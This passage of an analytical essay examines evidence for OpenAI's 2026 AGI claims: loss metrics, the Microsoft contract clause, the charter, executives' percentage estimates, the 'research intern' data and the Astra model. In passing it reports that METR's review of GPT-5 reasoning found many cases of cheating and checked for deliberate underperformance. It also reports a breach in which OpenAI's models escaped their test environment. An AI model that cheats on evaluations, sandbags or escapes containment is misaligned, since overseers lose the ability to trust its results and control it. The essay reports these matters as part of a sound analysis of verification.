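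A bigger problem is that the loss misses much of the progress in what models can do. By Mowshowitz's reading, the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Yet GPT-5 had already scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of that progress must have come from later training. This fits *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss also seems able to fall faster without finished models improving faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but METR found no change in the trend at that time in two indexes of what finished models can do.

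Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of models' progress doesn't show up in their loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved 52% as fast as the best such models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to companies like OpenAI. If it does, the loss misses about half of their progress. A low loss would then suggest that OpenAI had a strong starting point, but outsiders would still have to guess what it had built on top of it.

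### Checkable results and outside tests

Outsiders can check some of what unreleased models produce. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

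This is stronger evidence of ability than a loss figure, because finding such weaknesses is real work that experts had failed to do. But the agency confirmed only the finding, not how the companies got it. The public doesn't know how many attempts the models needed, what they cost to run, or how much the researchers helped.

Outside testers can learn more about an unreleased model than other outsiders can. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR examined GPT-5 before its 2025 release to see whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. To be more confident that its results weren't misleading, METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so part of the assessment depended on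 the company's word. METR was assessing danger, which is different from comparing a model with accountants, lawyers and office managers.

Testing before release also doesn't help with a model the company doesn't plan to release. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach, but only after it happened.

Deeper access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what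 to make of it.

OpenAI would have the same reason to keep details of its best internal system secret. Nothing it had published by 5 December lets outsiders compare that system with people across ordinary paid work, or even tell whether it is the one Altman meant. To check whether the system meets the Charter's definition of AGI, testers would have to choose the tasks themselves, know the harness and the computing budget, and be free to publish the system's failures.

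## What declaring AGI would change

If OpenAI had formally declared in 2025 that it had built AGI, Microsoft, its largest outside investor, could have lost valuable rights to OpenAI's technology. The two companies had rewritten their contract by August 2026. A declaration no longer seems to affect that contract, and very little else in law depends on the term "AGI".

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

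Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Announcing the deal, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing and would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). The deal therefore did not cover AGI. Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. That is a higher standard than the charter's, since a system can outperform most people at their jobs without matching the world's best at anything.

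OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, according to an older version of OpenAI's page on its corporate structure quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Microsoft's licenses covered only technology that came before that point. The Decoder reports that this limit was originally meant to stop a single profit-driven company from ending up with a technology that could change the world. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information.

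In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a financial definition of AGI, called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's exclusive rights if it determined that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The Information put those profits at about $100 billion, most of it Microsoft's, in a December 2024 report quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, that set Microsoft's target return at about seven times the $13 billion it had invested by then.

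The AI only had to be capable of earning that much. But Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this, so OpenAI could hardly have declared Sufficient AGI against Microsoft's wishes. The reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the board's earlier power or was added to it, and neither company has published the contract.

Profit is a poor test of general intelligence. A system that could only design drugs might earn $100 billion, and an AGI might earn very little if three competitors sold equally good systems and kept cutting their prices.

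OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause, but it affected OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval for OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed. Altman suggested that AGI was close, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year.

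Microsoft (2025) announced a compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement doesn't identify the panel's members or the definition they would apply. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it hadn't changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced another agreement, but the announcement didn't mention AGI.

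| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods and to models for internal use | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| The share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

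Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the new agreement eliminated it. An AGI condition could survive in the provisions on research, which the April announcement leaves out, but that is unlikely given Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. The clause's removal is weak evidence of how close either company thought AGI was, because according to The Decoder, they renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

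Under the October 2025 terms, if the panel had verified that an internal system was AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's internal models, probably including that one. OpenAI would also have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which was 20% as of mid-2025. On annualized revenue of $40 billion, that would be about $8 billion a year if the share covered all of it. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel was there to check the claim. Since April 2026, OpenAI no longer has that reason, but apparently no outside body has to examine the claim either.

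### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that companies racing to finish first would have no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but the promise would typically apply when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

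If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, the declaration would, if anything, release it from this promise rather than trigger it, because no other project could then build AGI first.

Altman's forecast is more awkward for OpenAI than a declaration would be. He expected an internal AGI in about four months, when Anthropic had already pulled ahead of OpenAI in some respects. If he was right, and meant AGI as the charter defines it, then Anthropic presumably had a better-than-even chance of building one within two years. OpenAI could still reply that it expected to get there first, or that Anthropic wasn't value-aligned or safety-conscious enough. The charter doesn't provide for anyone outside OpenAI to judge either point, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in judging its main rival unfavorably.

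It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. The charter was still on its website in August 2026, but Altman left the promise out of the principles he published that April. The closest passage is a prediction that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve slowing down, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work and did not include the promise among them.

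Altman also wrote in the principles that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why they change. He didn't explain there why he had omitted the promise, so it may formally still stand. But OpenAI used to give it more weight. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap ended with the October 2025 restructuring, and investors now hold ordinary stock that gains value as the company does.

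### Who could make the declaration

OpenAI's *Our structure* page once left it to the board to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but the current version no longer specifies who decides. It describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owned 26% of the Group at the time of the restructuring, but it has special voting rights and can appoint or replace the Group's directors at any time.

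A formal declaration would most likely come from one of these two boards. It would matter little which board made it, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Altman is one of 11 Foundation directors, and OpenAI classes the other ten as independent. They could disagree with him, but he could still, without asking them, tell a reporter that a system was AGI.

Declaring AGI would not start or stop anything in OpenAI's published structure. The Foundation's safety and security committee already oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't have a vote on OpenAI Group's board, which gives him some distance from the business. The Group is also already a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders.

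### Safety rules, AI laws and shareholders

OpenAI's safety rules depend on a model's particular abilities, not on whether it is called AGI. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An AI that could fully automate AI research would be at the Critical level. A system that excelled at accounting, law and office management might come much closer to the charter's definition of AGI and still not reach Critical in any area. When OpenAI found in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it didn't have to decide whether Astra was AGI.

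The best-known laws on advanced AI work in a similar way, though they often use computing power as a rough measure of ability. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, and has stricter requirements for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI could therefore have legal duties for the system Altman has in mind before anyone outside the company sees it, but calling the system AGI wouldn't add to them.

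A stock listing would make it riskier for OpenAI to use the word "AGI". American law already forbids companies, including private ones, from misleading investors about important facts when they sell shares. A company going public must also file a detailed description of its business and its risks, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. Listed companies get some legal protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but not for those made in connection with an initial public offering.

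Presenting the claim as an opinion wouldn't remove the risk either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a filing can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If OpenAI wrote that it believed it had built AGI, while its own tests showed the system failing at half of ordinary office work, investors would have a good argument that it should have disclosed the tests. A listing could therefore force OpenAI to disclose some of the evidence that outsiders now lack. It could also lead OpenAI's lawyers to keep the word "AGI" out of the filing.

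### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think declaring AGI shouldn't change anybody's plans. They argued this in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, after several commentators had called OpenAI's new model, o3, a kind of AGI.

They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion left no doubt that it worked and using it had immediate effects. They think AGI has neither property.

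Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could tell when a company had built AGI. They argue that the charter's definition describes the state of the world, not a property of a system. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so a laboratory test can't settle the question. Morris and colleagues would avoid this problem by asking what a system could do if people allowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can know even this until AI is in wide use, because testers can't reproduce the messiness of real workplaces. If they are right, even OpenAI couldn't know by December that an internal system met the charter's definition.

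This seems too strong. OpenAI could put a system to work in 50 accounting firms for six months and learn a great deal about accounting, long before AI had spread through the whole economy. It would need similar trials in many other jobs, though, and a few impressive demonstrations wouldn't be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers. Companies have to turn a model into useful products, train their staff and reorganize their work, and governments have to adapt their laws. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. One objection is that a capable agent, unlike electricity, could do part of the work of introducing AI. That might shorten the process considerably, but governments would still have to pass laws and hospitals would still have to decide whether to trust the agent.

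They make a similar point about rivalry between countries. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and in 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months matters little, and how well each country uses AI matters more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger depends on distinguishing a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people let it affect. They argue that people can supervise a system and limit its access however capable it is, and that businesses have strong reasons to do so. The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, is evidence against relying on this too much. They could fairly answer that the fault lay in the test environment, which people had designed and could improve. But limiting a system's power is harder when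 the system is good at getting around restrictions.

They are least certain about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They expect bottlenecks such as cost, limited computing and the need for real-world data to slow it down, but concede they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They don't think the possibility of self-improvement makes AGI a milestone, because a system could meet the usual definitions of AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them.

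They wrote that a declaration would have no implications for businesses. That was too broad when they published it, because the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft still depended on a declaration. The contract stopped depending on one 11 months later, in April 2026, which made their claim more accurate.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people react to announcements, even if most of the pair's premises are right. Investors may put more money into a company that says it has AGI, researchers may want to work there, and a government that fears falling behind may spend more or restrict exports. All of this could happen without any improvement in the system. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI, including their valuations and access to talent. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the mere promise of AGI is already tilting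 many debates about AI's effects on society. Altman seems to agree that the idea affects behavior, writing in a blog post quoted by Euronews that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things".

Narayanan and Kapoor could say that these reactions are mistakes, and that their advice was only about how people should react. But one person's mistake can change what it is sensible for someone else to do. A finance minister who thinks the word AGI is meaningless may still have to respond if a declaration sends stock prices up sharply or prompts a neighboring country to buy up scarce chips.

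The effect of declaring AGI is hard to predict. Investors who had already heard Altman's forecast would learn less from a declaration in December than from an unexpected one, and a casual remark should influence them less than a formal statement that the company might have to defend in court. When Astra came out in September, Siegler wrote that nothing was going to change overnight and complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

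Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, recommends in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) that anyone predicting a sudden change name the specific development that would cause it, such as the full automation of AI research. If OpenAI announced that its AI could now do all of its research without people, outsiders would at least know what evidence to ask for, and the company would have to treat that ability as critical under its own 2025 framework.

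## OpenAI's own measures of progress: Mark Chen's 80% and the AI research intern

OpenAI's leaders have described their progress in two ways. One is a percentage for progress toward AGI, like the 80% that Chen gave TIME, but nobody has explained what it measures. The other is a pair of dated goals for automating OpenAI's own research, the first of which the company announced in September 2026 that it had met. These goals come with data but cover only one kind of work.

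### What 80% could measure

Chen's 80% was an estimate of how far OpenAI had come toward AGI, not of its chance of getting there soon. OpenAI could be 80% of the way and still fail to reach it. Chen also could have been using any of several scales to measure progress.

If Chen meant that AI already does 80% of economically valuable work better than people, OpenAI would have met its charter's definition of AGI, which requires only "most" of that work, and he would have had no reason to think there was still some way to go. He could also have meant that OpenAI was 80% of the way to the charter's threshold. If that threshold is half of all economically valuable work, AI would do 40% of the work better than people.

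Or he may have been counting breakthroughs. If AGI needs five and researchers have made four, they are 80% of the way there. But researchers learn how many breakthroughs they needed only once they have finished, and the missing one could be the hardest. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities. If reliable memory were the only breakthrough missing, OpenAI would be 80% of the way there whether somebody solved it next month or in ten years.

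If Chen meant that 80% of the time to AGI had passed, the arrival date depends on when you start counting. Counting from OpenAI's founding in December 2015, about 10.7 years before the interview, AGI would arrive in spring 2029. For Altman's date to be right, the count would have to start in April 2025, which is an odd starting point for a company that has pursued AGI since it was founded.

Chen's 80% was most likely a rough impression. It is still some evidence, because he presumably wouldn't have picked 80% if he thought several basic ideas were missing. But people often say "80%" to mean that most of the work is done and something important is left, so we can't tell from his figure whether the rest will take four months or two years.

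### Brockman's figures from the spring

Brockman had reportedly given a similar estimate in early April 2026, putting OpenAI 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. In an interview that month, which Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far models trained on text could go, and that these models would get all the way to AGI.

In early May Brockman said 80%, this time in court. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, was suing to turn it back into a pure nonprofit. Brockman first took the stand on 4 May, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) covers his second day. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quoted him as saying that the models were "smart and capable but they're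 not fully connected to the world". He added that society was still working out how to integrate them, and Lopatto found the whole answer laughable.

Chen's explanation is more useful than his number because it describes what he thought was missing. If the models are already clever enough and lack only connections, much of the remaining work is on the harness and on getting access to companies' files and programs. Brockman had told Kantrowitz something similar about Codex, saying that the very hard part, building a capable AI, was done and that making it useful to everyone was the easier part. If so, OpenAI could cover the remaining 20% quickly, which would support Altman's forecast.

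But OpenAI can't do all of the connecting itself, because hospitals, courts and accounting firms would have to give the system access and change how they work. If Chen meant the same missing 20% as Brockman, part of it was outside OpenAI's control.

### Why the percentages don't give a date

Calculating when a line through these numbers would reach 100% is useful only as an illustration of how little we can conclude from them.

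Suppose Brockman gave his first estimate on 1 April and Chen gave his on 26 August, when TIME published it. The estimates are then 147 days, or about 4.8 months, apart. Chen's 80% leaves 20 points to go, and dividing 20 by the points gained per month gives the number of months remaining. The result depends on which end of Brockman's range is right.

| Brockman's estimate in early April | Points gained per month up to late August | When the line reaches 100% |
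|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | June 2027 |
| 75% | 1.0 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 0 | Never |

Altman's date was 127 days after publication. Gaining 20 points in that time would require almost five points a month, more than double the fastest pace in the table.

However, the projected date depends heavily on rounding. If Chen's "80%" was really 85% and Brockman's figure was really 70%, OpenAI had gained 15 points and had 15 to go. The line would then reach 100% on 20 January 2027, less than three weeks after Altman's deadline. Nobody can judge how close AGI is to within five points, so the method can't distinguish between January 2027 and April 2028.

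The line also joins guesses by two different people, so the increase may reflect a disagreement between them rather than progress. If we treat Brockman's 80% in May and Chen's 80% in August as a series, OpenAI made no progress toward AGI over the summer in which it finished Astra. It's more plausible that the two men were using different scales, or that "80%" had become the usual way for people at OpenAI to describe their position.

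Even careful estimates by one person might not increase at a steady rate. Progress could slow because researchers solve the easier problems first. It could also speed up as AI does more of the research, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models did fall about seven times faster after February 2026.

A percentage point of progress can also matter more at some stages than at others. Suppose an office task has ten steps, and an AI gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35% of tasks, and at 99% it completes 90%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore raise the share of finished tasks slowly for a long time and then quickly. A system that is 80% of the way there when measured by steps may be nearly useless on its own, yet quite close to being very useful.

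Chen's estimate is therefore compatible with Altman's forecast, but it would have been just as compatible with a forecast of 2028.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI has been more definite about automating its own research. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman and Pachocki set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Pachocki added that the automated researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI." OpenAI restated both goals in June 2026.

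In August, Pachocki said that Astra already met the first goal. The Japanese technology site Ledge.ai (2026) put that claim in its headline next to Altman's AGI forecast. OpenAI had reportedly also demonstrated its AI doing work that would take a junior researcher a week. A demonstration like this can show that the system sometimes does such work, but it is a poor guide to how often, because the company picks the example.

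OpenAI officially announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Altman repeated the claim on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. "We now have an AI research intern," he told an audience of 2,500 (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, then said the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help.

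Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. It also points out that the definition covers only well-defined tasks that a person directs and that take days instead of months. The complaint about self-grading is fair, but the limits seem reasonable for something called an intern, since nobody expects a human intern to choose a laboratory's research program.

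The automated AI researcher is supposed to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, as Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A manager might ask an intern to find out why a training run became unstable. A researcher would also have to decide whether the instability was worth a month of work and a large amount of computing. OpenAI still describes the researcher as working under human supervision, so even the 2028 goal doesn't require removing people entirely.

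### The evidence OpenAI gave

The best-known figure in the September report is that agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. In May, the agents' total was still below the humans'. The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. Kahn described it as three days of research output for each human day, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) both warn against treating it as a measure of productivity.

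The speedup is also limited when agents do only part of the research. If agents took over a share *s* of a project and did it instantly, the project would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Taking over 35% of the work would make it about 1.5 times as fast, and 80% would make it 5 times as fast. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity.

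Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated them on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task without human help and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
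|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement in seven months, and the October figure for longer tasks is consistent with what Patwardhan said at DevDay. But OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, and these rates only cover tasks of up to one working day. Success fell from 46% to 35% as tasks doubled in length. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would finish about 27% of tasks lasting one to two days and 20% of those lasting two to four. This extrapolates from only two numbers, so the real rates could be much higher or lower.

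A rate of 20% or 35% is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an AI research intern, because its definition allows for human direction. An agent that succeeds after a researcher corrects it twice still qualifies. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Human interns need correcting too, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many of the same tasks human interns would finish alone. The low rates matter more for AGI, because OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

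Some of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing tasks the agents are better at, rather than from the agents getting better. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers assigned equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the average success rate would be 52%. If they then learned from experience and made three-quarters of the assignments monitoring, it would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in ability.

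For the same reason, the 35% covers only the tasks that researchers delegated. If they delegated half of their day-long tasks, agents would be completing about 18% of all day-long tasks by themselves. Researchers probably also keep the tasks they expect agents to do badly.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August, though part of the increase may come from switching to more expensive models. Researchers probably wouldn't use agents this heavily if the agents were mostly a waste of time.

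The researchers criticized the agents' judgment. They said people had come up with the ideas behind Astra that OpenAI had sampled, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas. In September, OpenAI had found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote. The evidence therefore supports fairly well OpenAI's claim to have a useful intern, but suggests that the automated researcher is still some way off.

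### What a fair test would be

In a fairer test of the intern, people outside OpenAI would choose, say, 100 research tasks that each take a skilled researcher about three days. They would fix the list in advance so that nobody could drop the tasks the agents found difficult. The agents and a group of junior human researchers would then attempt the tasks with the same instructions and the same amount of help from a supervisor. Experts would grade the results without knowing which ones the agents had produced.

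With 100 attempts on each side, luck alone would typically shift the difference between the two success rates by about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would probably be real. The human attempts would take 300 working days, or four weeks for 15 junior researchers, which is a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

The graders would need enough time to catch subtle mistakes. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model in October and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether research tasks had succeeded and left out the ones with uncertain outcomes. If many of those were failures, the published success rates were too high.

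Anthropic has tried to measure a larger share of its research. It estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic weighted each task by how long it would take a person, so longer tasks counted for more. But Claude itself produced some of the ratings, which is an obvious weakness.

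An outside evaluator can also look at results instead of activity. METR examined Anthropic's research that autumn and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. It hadn't run a controlled experiment, so other causes remain possible, and faster improvement on clearly defined tasks may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended research. A similar study would still be a useful check on OpenAI's figures, because a laboratory can't improve the result just by running more agents.

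### AGI in 2026, but an automated researcher in 2028

Altman expected AGI by the end of 2026. Eleven days after TIME published his forecast, OpenAI confirmed that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both dates are when OpenAI expects these systems to arrive, then what Altman calls AGI must be less capable than the automated researcher, because OpenAI would have it for over a year before it had a system that could do AI research largely by itself.

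The charter's definition allows for this, because AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still be a mediocre AI researcher. The two dates are much harder to reconcile under Brockman's 2019 definition of AGI as mastering fields as well as the world's experts do. It would be very strange if a system had mastered most fields to that standard but couldn't do AI research, the field its makers know best.

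Altman's emphasis on invention also creates some tension, because one might expect a system that can invent things that matter to invent better AI. But a system could be brilliant at solving problems and still be bad at choosing which ones to work on. It doesn't have to make that choice when people give it a famous mathematical problem and check the answer afterwards. In AI research, somebody has to choose between hundreds of plausible experiments, each of which may take weeks and use scarce computing power.

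March 2028 could also be a cautious deadline that OpenAI expects to beat, as the company did say it was making strong progress. Alternatively, OpenAI may want extra time for safety. In an essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki wrote that the core challenge was not "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people part of the process. Safety could explain why OpenAI didn't bring the date forward after announcing that it had an intern, but it explains the original date less well, because OpenAI chose that date nine months before the Hugging Face breach led it to tighten its controls.

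OpenAI's publicity around Astra fits better with AGI being a lower bar than the automated researcher. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, it still described the automated researcher as something to build by 2028.

If AGI is the lower bar, Altman's forecast is easier to believe but also less dramatic than it sounds, because many people associate AGI with recursive self-improvement. On OpenAI's schedule, the system Altman expected by December would still need people to decide what to research.

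## Astra, the model behind the statement

OpenAI was already showing Astra to customers when Altman made his forecast, and it launched the model eight days after TIME published the forecast. Astra is therefore the best public evidence of what he had seen by then, even if he had a later system in mind.

### What TIME saw

At the customer demonstration where 16 agents worked on a mathematics problem, Astra also operated desktop software quickly, moving between applications. eWeek describes Astra as more like a persistent digital colleague than a chatbot.

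Astra's ability to use desktop software may matter as much as its mathematics. Engineers usually have to connect a model to each program through an API, an interface through which one program sends commands to another. Astra can often skip that step because it navigates software much as a person does, as Franzen explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Brockman had complained in May that the models weren't fully connected to the world. A model that can use the same software as an office clerk needs fewer such connections, though the employer still has to give it a login.

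"Quickly" here means compared with earlier models. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, took about 75. Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%, with credit for partly finished tasks. The post gives no human times for comparison, and its clips of Astra at work are edited excerpts.

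Long tasks can overflow a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Astra's holds 1,050,000 tokens, according to the forum announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. With earlier models, Codex summarized the work whenever the window filled up, and the summary could leave out why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround for missing long-term memory, but it should help with any task that lasts hours or days.

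Latent.Space (2026) tested the model before launch and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread of work. One agent can't have written all of those tokens, because writing a billion would take 116 days at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second. Most of them were probably text that the agent read, often repeatedly, or the output of other agents working for it.

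OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers that Astra may also stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. The guide offers standard instructions that make the model more independent, so Astra's autonomy, which matters for the charter's definition, depends partly on how people set it up.

### How a team of agents shares a problem

OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained how the 16 agents in the demonstration shared their problem. But OpenAI's documentation for developers explains how a team of agents running on Astra normally works:

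1. A main agent picks out parts of the task that don't depend on each other. It gives each part to a subagent, ideally with a clear question and a description of the expected result.
2. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own context window. Up to six run at once unless the developer changes the limit.
3. The main agent can send the subagents messages, wait for them or interrupt them.
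4. The main agent combines what they found into one answer.

Each agent has its own context window, which keeps one agent's failed attempts from cluttering another's context. However, a subagent doesn't have the others' findings unless it receives them. OpenAI therefore advises developers to leave short tasks and steps that depend on each other to the main agent. The agents share files, so two agents editing the same file have to coordinate.

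OpenAI trained Astra to delegate to subagents, but says it may do so less often than developers want. In ChatGPT, a setting called Ultra lets the model delegate without being asked, according to OpenAI's documentation. In one example from the documentation, three subagents review the same code, one for security risks, one for missing tests and one for anything that would make the code hard to maintain.

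The documentation covers splitting and joining in more detail than checking. A developer can ask one agent to check another's work, but the basic procedure doesn't require it. This matters when every part of an answer has to be right. If 16 agents each prove one step of a theorem, and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 44% chance of being correct (0.95¹⁶). If checking and repairs raised each step's chance to 99%, the proof's chance would rise to 85%. Latent.Space found that Astra could evaluate its subagents' work.

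### Ten open problems

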